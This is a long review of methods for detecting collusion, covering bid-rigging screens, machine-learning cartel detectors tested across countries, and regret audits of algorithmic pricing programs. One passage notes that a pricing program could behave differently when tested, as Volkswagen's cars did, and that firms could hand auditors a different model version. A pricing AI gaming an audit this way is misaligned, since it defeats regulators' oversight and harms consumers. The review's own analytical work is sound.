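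In Campania in 2010, the owners of four generating units priced themselves out of the day-ahead market on Sundays and holidays and took turns supplying the balancing market at about two and a half times the day-ahead price, until an anonymous tip exposed them. In Brindisi in 2016, one producer started holding back power on its own and another followed, apparently without any communication. The authority did not charge them with collusion, but Proz and Huber label the episode as tacit collusion. The Brindisi case resembles the problem of independent pricing programs more closely than a cartel with secret meetings does, but its label is less certain, because a large producer can profit from withholding power without anyone's cooperation.

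Proz and Huber calculated 12 screens from offers in the balancing market and added four from the day-ahead market: the number of offers, the quantity offered, and how much of each the market accepted. Their detector takes a weighted average of the predictions of five learning methods. Using only the four suspected units' offers, the detector was right 61 percent of the time in Campania and 90 percent in Brindisi with the balancing-market screens alone. Adding the day-ahead screens raised this to 79 and 96 percent. The Campania figures are uncertain because there were only 37 distinct tenders, and each test used about nine of them.

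When they included all producers in the surrounding zones, the balancing-market screens alone reached 99.9 percent accuracy in Campania and 98.2 percent in Brindisi. Such high accuracy is suspicious. In the larger Campania data set, the collusive tenders all took place on Sundays and holidays, while the competitive ones took place after the cartel had ended, on every day of the week. A detector could tell summer Sundays from later weekdays without learning anything about collusion. The paper's statistics show that one screen, kurtosis (a measure of how extreme the outlying offers are), perfectly separates the collusive tenders from the competitive ones across all 428. Accuracy was much lower in the smaller Campania data set, where the competitive tenders also took place on Sundays and holidays, though that set had fewer tenders to learn from. Proz and Huber warn of overfitting, which means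 learning quirks of the data that won't recur elsewhere.

### Do the screens fit prices set by software?

Online shops and petrol stations post prices instead of bidding for contracts. There are no losing bids, because a more expensive seller may still attract some customers, and nobody needs to submit a sham price to let a rival win. The relative distance requires at least two losing bids, so it can't be computed in the standard two-seller market. The coefficient of variation across sellers is zero there whether both charge the competitive price of 1.473 or both charge 1.78, so it can't distinguish between the two cases.

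An authority can still measure how prices vary over time. But as *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) points out, a learning program's prices fluctuate less as its random exploration fades. A program that chooses at random from the 15 prices in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues has a coefficient of variation of about 0.098. Once the program settles on a single price, the coefficient is zero. An authority using the perch threshold of 0.058 would therefore clear the program while it was experimenting and flag it afterwards, whether the price it settled on was competitive or collusive.

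Looking for structural breaks has a similar drawback, because a break may show only that a firm has bought a new program. Assad and colleagues used breaks to date the adoption of software at German petrol stations, including stations without local competitors.

When prices change frequently, the result also depends on how often the authority records them. The two phone-case sellers' programs, for example, undercut each other from $20 to $15 and then return to $20 every night. If the price falls evenly and the authority records it throughout the day, the coefficient of variation is about 0.08 and the sellers pass the perch screen. If the authority uses daily averages instead, it sees $17.50 every day, so the coefficient is zero and the screen flags the same sellers.

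When demand changes, steady prices can be a sign of competition rather than collusion. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, simulated two Q-learning sellers of identical products that learn whether demand is high or low before they set their prices. When the sellers valued future profits highly, most pairs charged the same supracompetitive price at both levels of demand, which is the pattern the screen is meant to detect. When they valued future profits moderately, most pairs charged less when demand was high, because undercutting a rival is most profitable then. Competing sellers would charge about the same price at both levels, because costs in this market are constant.

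Ye also found that the usual pattern among patient sellers changed when their programs could remember past demand as well as past prices. An investigator who sees only the prices cannot tell what a program remembers.

Prices that rise and fall together are also weak evidence of collusion, since independent programs may be reacting to the same change in demand. The OECD lists correlated prices as a marker only where costs and demand don't explain them. Checking this for online sellers requires demand data that an authority may not have.

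*Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020) proposes a statistical test designed with algorithmic pricing in mind. It argues that older econometric tests produce too many false positives because they assume firms are in equilibrium. Pricing programs that are still learning often aren't in equilibrium, which is a serious problem for any test that treats a departure from competitive equilibrium as a sign of collusion.

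Researchers have tried several screens on posted prices, mostly for petrol. *Ex-post Evaluation of Mean-Variance Cartel Filters* examined seven prosecuted cartels among Brazilian petrol stations, which gave 14 combinations of fuel and location. The screens, which looked for high average prices or margins with little variation, missed most of the 14. These cartels were run by people, so screens for steady prices can fail on posted prices even when no pricing algorithms are involved. *Won't Get Fooled Again* applies supervised learning to Brazilian petrol prices and adds measures of the shape of the price distribution. With this method, researchers don't have to assume that low variation means collusion, but they do need known cases of collusion, which are lacking for independent pricing programs.

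Other methods don't need labelled examples. Bantle's *Screen for Collusive Behavior* (2024) used machine learning to look for unusual pricing at German petrol stations, the same market Assad and colleagues studied, and found various anomalies. Without knowing which stations colluded, we can't tell how many of these anomalies came from collusion rather than other causes, such as new software.

*Detecting resale price maintenance with unsupervised machine learning* used online prices for five groups of products from a comparison website to look for resale price maintenance, in which a manufacturer dictates what shops may charge. The method clustered products by signs such as similar prices across shops and few price changes, and it found clusters that fitted this description. But shops in such a scheme follow a manufacturer's price, whereas programs that undercut each other all day and reset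 at night would change their prices constantly and could still keep them high.

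## What can be detected with access to the algorithm or its data?

Market prices rarely show what a seller would have earned by charging less. A pricing program's own records can show this, as long as the program sometimes tries other prices. Harrington also discussed reading a program's code or running it on made-up market data. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) argue that a neural network's behavior is hard to predict from its code, and that expert reviews are costly and may leak trade secrets. They add that a test covers only a small share of the situations a program will meet, and that a program could behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

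Hartline and colleagues would instead audit the records a program keeps while it sets real prices. Their audit isn't trained on past cartels, so it can't misapply patterns from one industry to another. The auditor needs a range that must contain the seller's cost, rather than the exact figure, but the verdict can depend on how wide that range is.

### Profit left on the table

The audit measures regret, the extra profit a seller could have earned by charging other prices, given what its rivals did. When both sellers in the standard market charge 1.70, each earns 0.304 per period. Either could have earned 0.321 by charging about 1.57 while the other stayed at 1.70, so each has a regret of 0.017. Regret is zero when both charge the competitive price of 1.473, and about 0.074 when both charge the monopoly price of 1.925.

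This calculation can expose tacit collusion because it holds the rival's price fixed. A seller that stays at 1.70 to avoid a price war may be acting sensibly, but it still has a regret of 0.017. A related measure, policy regret, allows for rivals' reactions. Hartline and colleagues reject it because programs that minimise it can end up colluding.

The audit also works where nobody punishes price cuts. If one vendor's software sets two landlords' rents jointly, each landlord could earn more by charging a little less, and the audit would measure that gain as regret.

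Hartline and colleagues use a strict version called calibrated regret:

$$R = \max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the unit cost, $p_t$ is the price in period $t$, and $x_t(p)$ is the quantity the seller would have sold in that period at price $p$. The rule $\sigma$ swaps prices, for example by replacing every 1.70 with 1.57 and leaving every 1.50 unchanged. The formula uses the rule that would have earned the most. A weaker measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit only with the profit from charging one fixed price throughout.

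The weaker measure, external regret, can miss collusion by a seller that knows something about its customers. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, buyers value each of two products at between 0 and 1. One seller always charges 0.66. The other can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Charging every buyer the same price would not have earned this second seller more, so its external regret isn't positive. But its calibrated regret is positive, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66 and keeping the 0.30 price.

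*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows that the weaker measure can fail even if neither seller has such knowledge. In its example, one seller steers a common type of learning program toward high prices a substantial share of the time. Both sellers earn more than they would by competing, yet the external regret of both shrinks toward zero.

### Estimating sales that never happened

For the 2024 audit, a seller must record in every period the probability that its program would choose each possible price, the price the program chose, and the quantity sold. The records don't include how much the seller would have sold at another price in the same period, so the auditor estimates this from the program's random experiments.

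Suppose a program charges 1.70 in 95 percent of periods and otherwise picks at random from the 15 prices that Calvano and colleagues used. It picks one of these, 1.584, about once in 300 periods. If the seller sells 0.55 units at that price, the auditor enters 0.55 × 300 = 165 units for that period and zero for every period with a different price. Each entry is far off, but over many periods the average approaches the correct 0.55. Statisticians call this a propensity-score estimator.

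The auditor then estimates regret for every plausible unit cost and keeps the lowest estimate. The seller passes if this estimate plus a margin of error is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the regret the regulator tolerates. The margin is wide for a program that rarely experiments, so a seller can't pass just by producing too little evidence.

A firm can make its program auditable by having it occasionally charge a random price. In the standard market, a seller whose rival charges 1.70 would lose only about 0.6 percent of its profit by choosing its price at random in 5 percent of periods and giving its best reply in the rest.

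Collecting enough data is much harder. With $k$ possible prices, a highest price $\bar p$, a lowest probability $\underline{\pi}$ for any price and an accepted error probability $\eta$, the formula for the number of periods is

$$T \ge 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\eta}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2$$

The seller above has 15 prices up to 1.97, and the error probability is 5 percent. To be sure of failing a seller whose regret is 0.017, the regulator has to set $r$ at 0.0085. The formula then gives about 20 trillion periods, or more than 600,000 years at one price per second.

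This is a worst-case guarantee, and useful estimates need far less data. By a rough calculation, it would take about 400,000 periods to distinguish a regret of 0.017 from zero at the single price of 1.584, or nearly four years at one price every five minutes. Most of that data is needed because the method allows demand to change arbitrarily between periods. If the auditor knew that demand was stable, a few sales at 1.584 would be enough. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* acknowledges that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales. A landlord who signs a few hundred leases a year couldn't supply enough data.

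### Prices the program never tried

The 2024 audit requires a program to have a nonzero probability of charging every price in every period. A seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices, so *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* drops this requirement. For a price the program never charges, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the records allow. Raising a price doesn't increase sales, so this is the quantity sold at the next lower price the program uses. If the program uses no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. The resulting regret is called pessimistic regret. The paper proves that no audit can be more lenient than this and still reliably fail sellers whose regret persists.

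Suppose a seller facing a rival at 1.70 tries every price on the grid except the highest, 1.97. At 1.931 it sells 0.233 units. The auditor assumes it would sell the same amount at 1.97, for a profit of 0.226. That is well below the 0.321 profit it can earn at 1.57, so avoiding 1.97 does not worsen the seller's audit result.

A seller that never experiments with its prices does badly in the audit, even if it is competitive. Suppose it always charges 1.473 and sells 0.471 units. The auditor has to assume that it would also have sold 0.471 units at 1.97, which would add 0.234 to its profit whatever its cost. The seller therefore fails, although its true regret is zero.

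Some firms may not have recorded the probabilities with which their programs chose each price. If a program changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can estimate these probabilities from how often each price appeared over a short period. But nobody has yet designed a way to test from the data whether a program changes slowly enough for this to work.

### A higher cost can explain a higher price

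Even with perfect demand data, the result depends on the seller's cost. The table shows a seller's regret when it and its rival both charge 1.70, for different costs an auditor might assume. The true cost is 1.

| Assumed unit cost | Most profitable price against 1.70 | Regret at 1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.57 | 0.017 |
| 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.007 |
| 1.20 | 1.67 | 0.001 |
| 1.258 | 1.70 | 0 |

If the seller's cost were 1.258, its best price would be 1.70, and two sellers with that cost charging 1.70 would be competing. An auditor who thinks that cost is possible therefore can't reject competition, however long the records are. An auditor who tolerates a regret of 0.005 would clear the seller if a cost of just 1.13 were possible. A cost of 1.531 would justify even the monopoly price.

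*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* tests whether learning programs can produce this problem by themselves. Two Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 set prices for a million rounds, picking a price at random 1 percent of the time. Over 100 runs, they most often settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, above an example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was only about 0.003, so an auditor who considered that cost possible would clear the seller. Better estimates of demand wouldn't help, because even when regret was calculated from the true demand, the seller still looked competitive at an assumed cost of 0.25.

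The comparison leaves out the audit's margin of error. At 95 percent confidence, the published formula gives a margin of about 150 for these records, although no seller in this market can earn as much as 1 per round. Every seller would fail the audit with that margin included, so the simulation illustrates the cost problem but doesn't show that the complete audit works.

A regulator could narrow the range of possible costs by studying the industry, as courts do under the rule of reason. Both papers also suggest requiring software vendors to record the costs their customers enter. These records would have exposed the simulated Q-learners, which used their true costs, but they wouldn't expose a firm that enters a false cost to make its program charge more.

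### What low regret leaves out

An auditor who knows the sellers' costs can still find zero regret at some supracompetitive prices. In the earlier example based on Brown and MacKay's work, one seller changes its price weekly, the other responds at once, and the average price index is 0.26. If the auditor counts each week as one period, the slow seller's sales at any price already reflect the fast seller's response to that price. Both sellers are then choosing their most profitable prices, so both pass.

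The audit may also clear one of two sellers in a high-priced market. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* reports a finding by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024) that prices can exceed the competitive level when only one seller has vanishing calibrated regret. The rival that keeps prices up would fail the audit, so a regulator has to audit every seller.

Conversely, a seller may fail the test because its software is poor. The kettle shop that never tried a price below 1.70 has the same regret as one that fears retaliation. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* considers this acceptable because a firm that wants to make money has no good reason to use a program that optimises badly. That may justify a rule for pricing software, but failing the test doesn't prove collusion, and under Harrington's definition the shop that never tried lower prices isn't colluding.

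### Train one seller again

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021), a preliminary draft, proposes looking for a different kind of missed profit from the one in the regret audit. The regret audit estimates what a seller would have earned if its rival's prices had stayed the same. Courthoud instead retrains one program while its rival responds according to its own frozen policy.

The draft first shows why a list of a program's inputs isn't enough. For a simple market like the one in the 2020 experiment, Harrington had discussed prohibiting programs that base their prices on a rival's past prices. Courthoud simulated Q-learners that saw only their own last price and chose among five prices. Over 100 runs, their profits still ended closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When one seller was forced to cut its price, its rival did not react, but the seller that had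 made the cut went even lower in the next period before returning to the old price.

Courthoud calls this self-punishment and argues that it meets Harrington's definition of collusion. That reading is doubtful, because a firm that replaced its own program could undercut the rival without the rival responding. The behaviour does explain why the programs fail to find a better strategy. Late in training they rarely experiment, and even more rarely twice in a row. A program that chooses at random once in 100 periods does so in two consecutive periods only about once in 10,000. It learns that a price cut followed by its usual reaction loses money, but not that it could do better by cutting its price and keeping it low.

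To test for this, Courthoud froze one seller and reset the other's exploration to its starting level. The retrained seller learned to earn more, both when inputs were restricted and when sellers could see each other's prices. As a control, Courthoud fixed the rival's price at the competitive level. Retraining then did not raise the seller's profit, because it was already playing its best response.

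The later audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso supports the idea. Only 124 of their 2,048 Q-learners were already following their best plan, so a retraining test with enough exploration should find a gain for about 94 percent of such sellers.

The control is too easy, however, because a real competitor changes its price. Suppose both sellers charge 1.473 and the rival always responds to the last price it saw with the price that earns it the most profit. A retrained seller could learn to charge 1.635, like the slow seller in the earlier example, and raise its profit from 0.223 to 0.237, even though neither seller had been colluding. An auditor could avoid mistaking this gain for evidence of collusion by checking the direction of the price change, since exploiting a collusive rival usually means charging less.

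The test can also miss collusion that works well. If two patient sellers charge the monopoly price and both use a grim trigger, neither can earn more by deviating. Retraining would therefore yield no gain, while the regret audit would measure a regret of about 0.074. The test works on Q-learners because their collusion has flaws that leave room for retraining to raise profit.

### Using old experiments instead

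Courthoud concedes that retraining is impractical in a real market, because the firm would lose money while its program experimented and all its rivals would have to stop learning. The draft therefore uses experiments the program has already run. For each price in each state, the auditor looks up the most recent profit and the state that followed, then calculates the best policy from these records. This requires data from only one firm.

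In the simulations, the new policies charged less than the old ones when the sellers had been colluding. Their gains in profit were noisy when each seller saw only its own last price, and not significant when it also saw its rival's. Courthoud suspects that the new policies fitted chance features of the records. With the rival fixed at the competitive price, the method again found no better policy.

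Using only the latest observation keeps the data current, but one observation can be misleading. Averaging over a longer period would reduce the noise but bring in records from when the rival behaved differently. If a program has stopped experimenting, even its latest record for an unusual price may be very old. Courthoud also measured the gains by running the new policy against the actual rival, which an authority couldn't do with one firm's data. The authority would see only that the new policy recommended lower prices.

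### Did the firms tune their programs to compete?

Firms also choose how their programs learn. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that a regulator should ask whether each firm chose its learning settings to maximise its own profit or somebody coordinated the settings across firms. The question matters especially when one platform supplies software to competing sellers.

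The paper simulates two Q-learning firms that sell identical products and have no costs. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 6, and the firm with the lower price gets all the customers. Each firm picks one of ten values for each of three settings: the learning rate, the exploration rate and the weight on future profit. This gives a million pairs of settings. Each pair plays 40 runs of 40,000 rounds, and each firm's score is its average profit during learning.

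Each firm's settings were the best reply to the other's in only one pair. In that pair, both programs learned slowly, gave little weight to the future and chose at random about 28 percent of the time. Their prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The most profitable combinations for the two firms had unequal settings, and usually at least one of the programs chose at random very often.

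The proposed test checks whether two sellers' prices look like those of the competitively tuned pair, which should be noisy, similar between the sellers and close to the bottom of the price range. The paper suggests comparing observed prices with simulated ones using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 80 percent of the simulated prices are 2 or lower but only 30 percent of the observed ones are, the gap at a price of 2 is 50 percentage points. If the largest gap is big enough, the test rejects the hypothesis that both firms tuned their programs competitively.

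Failing the test is weak evidence of collusion. Two shops that always charged the competitive price would fail it, because their prices wouldn't be noisy. Few real shops would keep choosing more than a quarter of their prices at random, so almost any market might fail. The paper reports no error rates.

The benchmark also depends on how firms judge their software. When the researchers scored the programs on what they had learned by the end, rather than on their profits along the way, the best settings were a weight of 0.99 on future profit and random choices 44 percent of the time. A firm that trains its program in a simulator before using it has good reason to judge it this way.

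The researchers go further and treat steady high prices as a sign that designers coordinated. They say that exploration which fades over time, as in the 2020 experiment, is not a best reply. But the firms in their simulation could choose only constant exploration rates, so the simulation doesn't establish this. They also acknowledge a more basic limit, that nobody outside the firms knows what algorithms the firms use.

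### Can the auditor trust the records?

All these methods depend on information that the audited firm controls. A firm could leave out periods, misreport sales or invent the probabilities that its program gave to each price. Hartline and colleagues say that cryptography could let a seller prove it drew its price from the recorded distribution. An auditor would still need other evidence, such as payment records and invoices, to verify the seller's sales and costs.

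Language models are also difficult to audit in practice because their output doesn't normally include the probability of each price they could have chosen. To estimate these probabilities, the auditor would have to repeat the same request many times or pool prices from similar periods.

Retraining and the forced-deviation tests on language models usually require a copy of the program. The firm may supply a different version from the one it uses, or update its software soon afterwards. Even an accurate copy goes out of date if the original keeps learning. The regret audit avoids these problems by using data from the deployed program, but its result applies only to the period the records cover.

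*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* illustrates this with a program that secretly flips a coin before the first round and then runs either a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive algorithm, the seller passes. The paper proves that no audit of the records can consistently estimate the program's average regret over both outcomes, so its audit judges only what the program did. Hartline and colleagues propose that sellers pass the test continually, but leave open how to run it without fixing the number of periods in advance.

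## How well do detectors trained on known cartels work in other markets?

Unlike the regret audit, most detectors based on screens are trained on tenders already known to be rigged or competitive. Researchers have repeatedly tested these detectors on markets left out of the training data, and these tests are the largest body of evidence on whether detectors work in other markets. All of the tests concern human cartels that rigged public tenders, and none involves a pricing algorithm.

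### The same signal at different levels

Bid rigging tends to make the bids for a contract more alike. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) reports this kind of distortion in every cartel market it studied except school milk in Ohio. But normal variation in bids differs from market to market. The table gives the average coefficient of variation of the bids in five of the paper's markets, four in Swiss construction and one in Brazilian oil infrastructure.

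| Market | Rigged tenders | Competitive tenders |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss A | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| Swiss B | 0.035 | 0.083 |
| Swiss C | 0.074 | 0.108 |
| Swiss D | 0.034 | 0.091 |
| Brazil | 0.068 | 0.173 |

The Brazilian cartel's bids varied nearly as much as those of competing firms in Swiss market A. A cut-off of 0.12, halfway between the Brazilian averages for rigged and competitive tenders, would flag more than three quarters of the competitive tenders in Swiss markets A and B. A cut-off of 0.059, the corresponding midpoint for Swiss market B, would miss at least half of the rigged tenders in Brazil.

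A rule that works on one cartel can fail on another in the same country and industry. Wallimann and colleagues also took the simple rule that had worked well in Ticino and applied it to the See-Gaster and Graubünden cartels, using tenders in which every bidder colluded. It was right 61.7 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent in Ticino, and caught only a third of the rigged tenders. Models trained on those two cartels did about 20 percentage points better. Adjusting the rule's cut-offs helped, but an authority can do that only if it already knows of cases in the new market.

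Detectors that use machine learning to combine many screens can also lose accuracy in a new market. Huber, Imhof and Ishii (2022), in *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels*, tested such models on tenders from Switzerland and from Okinawa in Japan. The models classified 88 to 93 percent of tenders correctly when trained and tested in Okinawa, and 82 to 88 percent when the two countries' data were pooled. The rates fell substantially when the models were trained in one country and tested in the other. The pooled result doesn't show that the models work in a new country, because they had seen examples from both.

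The choice of screens seems to carry over between markets better than the cutoffs used to flag collusion. Imhof and Wallimann (2021) computed screens for groups of bidders in Swiss, Japanese and Italian data, and in all three countries the most useful screens measured how much the group's bids varied and how evenly they were spread. They trained and tested within each country, so their results don't show whether a model trained in one country would work in another.

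### Price limits and crowded tenders

Huber and Imhof (2021), in *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging*, avoid the problem of levels by rescaling the bids in each tender so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The sham tender from earlier, with bids of 100, 106, 106.5 and 107, becomes 0, 0.86, 0.93 and 1. The competitive one, with bids of 100, 104, 109 and 115, becomes 0, 0.27, 0.60 and 1.

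Huber and Imhof then plot each firm's rescaled bids against those of every rival it met over a period, making one picture per firm. When firms collude, the bottom-left corner stays empty, because two cartel members don't both bid low for the same contract. A convolutional neural network, a program widely used to recognise images, learns to classify each picture as coming from a cartel period or a competitive one. They had 287 pictures from Okinawa and 240 from Switzerland, and averaged their results over 20 runs.

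| Trained in | Tested in | All pictures right | Collusive ones right | Competitive ones right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan | 90.4% | 92.6% | 88.4% |
| Switzerland | Switzerland | 91.6% | 88.4% | 93.6% |
| Japan | Switzerland | 85.4% | 96.1% | 78.3% |
| Switzerland | Japan | 78.8% | 62.3% | 95.2% |

The within-country figures are probably too high. If two firms bid for the same contract, that pair of bids appears in both firms' pictures, and a random split can put one picture in the training data and the other in the test data. In the Swiss data, all the collusive pictures come from Ticino, while 128 of the 144 competitive ones come from other regions, so the network may have partly learned to recognise Ticino. The true loss of accuracy across the border could therefore be smaller than the table shows. Huber and Imhof (2023) later published the work in a journal as *Flagging cartel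 participants with deep learning based on convolutional neural networks*. Imhof and colleagues summarise that version's accuracy as 95 percent within a country and 84 percent across countries.

The average also doesn't show which kind of mistake the network makes. After training in Switzerland, it missed more than a third of the Japanese cartel pictures but rarely flagged a competitive firm. Hermstrüwer and Imhof found the opposite problem in Japan, where detectors trained elsewhere raised a very large number of false alarms. They report this in an article for ProMarket, a website on competition policy, that summarises their paper "Cross-Jurisdictional Machine Predictions in Antitrust".

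They attribute this to Japanese tender rules, which set upper and lower limits on bids. Suppose the four competitive firms above may not bid more than 106, and they bid 100, 103, 105 and 106 instead. The coefficient of variation falls from 0.061 to 0.026, lower than in the sham tender, although the firms have not colluded. This is a concept shift because the same low value now has a different meaning.

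The pictures avoid this error because rescaling removes the overall spread of the bids. But they may be affected by the number of bids, which averaged 14 to 16 per contract in Okinawa and about seven in Ticino. Huber and Imhof mention this difference as a possible reason for the weaker transfer. It would be consistent with the missed cartels if pictures with more bids have fewer obvious gaps.

### Following firms from one tender to the next

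A competitive tender can look rigged by chance. If one in five does, independently of the others, five in a row will all look rigged only about once in 3,000 times. Hermstrüwer and Imhof therefore add measures of how each firm has bid over time, such as its average over its last five tenders or over all the tenders in the data.

One study uses nearly 30,000 bids from Switzerland, Finland, Sweden, Japan, Brazil and the United States. To measure transfer, the researchers train on all the countries but one and then classify the bids in the country they left out. This imitates the situation of an authority that has no solved cases of its own and uses cases from abroad. Each classification combines three methods based on decision trees.

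In Finland, accuracy was 76 percent with screens for single tenders and nearly 90 percent when the detector also tracked firms over time. In Sweden and Switzerland, it was above 75 percent. So the article's headline figure of more than 85 percent for institutionally similar markets seems to come mainly from Finland.

Averaging a firm's results over many tenders reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove the effect of Japan's price limits, which affect every tender. A competitive Japanese firm will therefore look just as suspicious over 50 tenders as over one. An average over all of a firm's tenders presumably also includes later ones, which an authority screening current bids wouldn't have.

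Imhof and colleagues use the same idea in a different form. They describe each tender with nine screens and link it to other tenders with mostly the same bidders. If firms A, B, C and D bid for one contract and A, B, C and E for another, the tenders share three of five firms, so their similarity $J_{ij}$ is 0.6. The strength of the link also depends on how far apart the tenders were in time:

$$e_{ij} = J_{ij}\,e^{-(t_i-t_j)^2/\lambda}$$

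Here $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the dates of the two tenders, and $\lambda$, which is learned in training, controls how quickly a link fades. The program, a graph attention network, then replaces each tender's features with a weighted average of its own features and its neighbours', with weights proportional to $e^{e_{ij}}$. It does this twice before classifying each tender.

If a tender has 20 neighbours from the same date, each with a similarity of 0.6, its own features receive only about 7 percent of the weight in the first round of this averaging. Weighting neighbours this heavily suits data in which researchers have labelled whole periods as collusive or competitive, because neighbouring tenders then usually have the same label. It is less suitable for detecting a cartel that rigs some contracts and competes for others.

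Imhof and colleagues started with eight construction markets, four in Switzerland and four in Okinawa. They tested detectors on each market after training them on the other seven. A graph network had an average accuracy of 91.4 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for an ensemble of standard methods that judged each tender separately. When they added one market each from Finland, Sweden and Brazil, the averages fell to 84.4 and 74.3 percent.

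In most of these tests, the network had already trained on data from the same country. When it was tested on a Swiss market, its training data included three other Swiss markets. The four Okinawan markets are contracts of different sizes in the same region, and they share some firms. Only the tests on Finland, Sweden and Brazil used a country with no data in the training set.

| Left-out country | Graph network | Standard methods |
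|---|---|---|
| Finland | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Sweden | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| Brazil | 69.0% | 60.0% |
| Average | 71.2% | 67.4% |

An authority in a country without solved cases should therefore expect this network to score closer to 71 percent than to 91 percent, and to do only slightly better than simpler methods.

Even the 91.4 percent involves some luck, because Imhof and colleagues tried several dozen training settings and reported the one with the best average on the test markets. Before they fine-tuned, 15 learning rates gave averages between 79.0 and 89.4 percent, with a mean of about 85 percent. An authority that doesn't know which tenders in its own market are rigged can't pick the best setting this way.

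### From roads to oil and milk

The Brazilian cartel rigged contracts for oil infrastructure. These projects are larger and more varied than road works, so bids differ more even when firms collude. Hermstrüwer and Imhof say that models trained on construction wrongly classify such bids as competitive. In its test, the graph network missed half of the rigged Brazilian tenders. The network hadn't trained on any Brazilian tenders, so it can't be the whole explanation that there were too few for it to learn robust patterns, as Imhof and colleagues say.

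The graph network did worse on Ohio milk tenders, where it flagged 22 percent of those labelled collusive and 27 percent of those labelled competitive. Its AUROC was 0.49, so it did no better than guessing. Hermstrüwer and Imhof's models also did worse than a coin flip there.

The Ohio case differs from the others in more than the product, so the change of industry may not be the only reason detectors do badly there. More than three quarters of the tenders in the test had exactly three bids, the minimum for calculating all the screens. Cartel members also colluded partly by not bidding at all, which leaves no sham bids to examine. *Collusion Detection with Graph Neural Networks* (Gomes, Kueck and colleagues, 2024) reports that even a detector trained on Ohio milk had a balanced accuracy of only 61 percent. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of collusive cases that a detector catches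 and the share of competitive cases that it clears, so guessing gives 50 percent.) The milk suppliers' collusion had left a clear trace in how their bids changed with distance, but none of these screens measures distance.

The Brazilian cartel is better evidence of a failed transfer, because a detector trained on Brazilian data does well there. Gomes and colleagues' graph network had a balanced accuracy of 92 percent when they trained and tested it on Brazilian data, but it flagged almost nothing in Brazil when they trained it on Japanese data.

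In the hardest of these tests, Gomes and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on data from only one country at a time (Japan, Brazil, Italy or the United States) and applied them unchanged to the other three countries and to two Swiss data sets. In 38 of the 40 combinations, the average balanced accuracy was between 38 and 57 percent. The best result was 78 percent, for a graph network trained on construction data from Okinawa and applied to construction data from Ticino.

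Some of the networks' inputs were unlikely to work well in other countries. One was the size of each bid. In Japan, collusion was more common in larger contracts, so a network trained on Japanese tenders can learn that large bids are suspicious, which may be useless elsewhere. The Italian tenders were also unusual in awarding the contract to the bid closest to a trimmed average of all the bids. Firms that collude under this rule try to shift the average, so they have no reason to protect a chosen low bidder from close rivals.

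*Where is the Limit?* (Wallimann, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2025) examines how similar the training market has to be to the new one. Models flagged cartels well when they had comparable training data, but their performance was limited without such data from the same industry. The paper advises authorities to be very cautious about training models on cases from other industries.

An authority could try to solve this by training a detector on as many kinds of cartel as possible. *Public procurement cartels*, by Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, covers 73 cartels from Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden between 2004 and 2021. Many public databases don't record losing bids, so the study combines price screens with other signs, such as the number of bidders and the use of subcontractors. Some cartels submit extra sham bids while others hold bids back, so either a high or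 a low number of bidders can be a sign of collusion. A random forest can handle this because the effect of the number of bidders on its prediction can vary with the other signs.

Fazekas and colleagues' best model was right 70 to 84 percent of the time across all the cartels. A model trained and tested on a single cartel was right 97 percent of the time according to the paper's abstract, or 94 percent according to its introduction. The gap measures how much harder it is to recognise many kinds of cartel than one. But they tested the model on a random sample of cases, not on a country or market left out of the training data, so the 70 to 84 percent is weak evidence of how well it would work in a market with no known cartels. They also found that adding cartels from other countries usually improved accuracy for a given country, though unevenly, which is more relevant to transfer. Hermstrüwer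 and Imhof found that Japanese data didn't help in Finland, Sweden or Switzerland.

### Who decided which tenders were rigged?

The Japanese competition authority established collusion only for the largest class of Okinawan contracts, but Imhof and colleagues label tenders from before the investigation as collusive in all four classes. In the smallest class, the firms that the authority punished made just 3.7 percent of the bids in those tenders. They justify this partly with a result from Huber and colleagues, whose detector had classified 90 percent of such tenders without a punished firm as collusive. Imhof and colleagues therefore test one screen-based detector on labels justified partly by the output of another.

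Gomes and colleagues appear to have labelled largely the same data differently. They count 8 percent of the Okinawan bids as collusive, whereas 49 percent of the bids in Imhof and colleagues' data belong to tenders labelled collusive. The 8 percent is close to the share of bids that the punished firms made before the investigation, so Gomes and colleagues probably count other firms' bids in the same tenders as competitive. A coefficient of variation has the same value for every bid in a tender, so it can't separate these two groups. This may be one reason the two studies reach such different conclusions about transfer.

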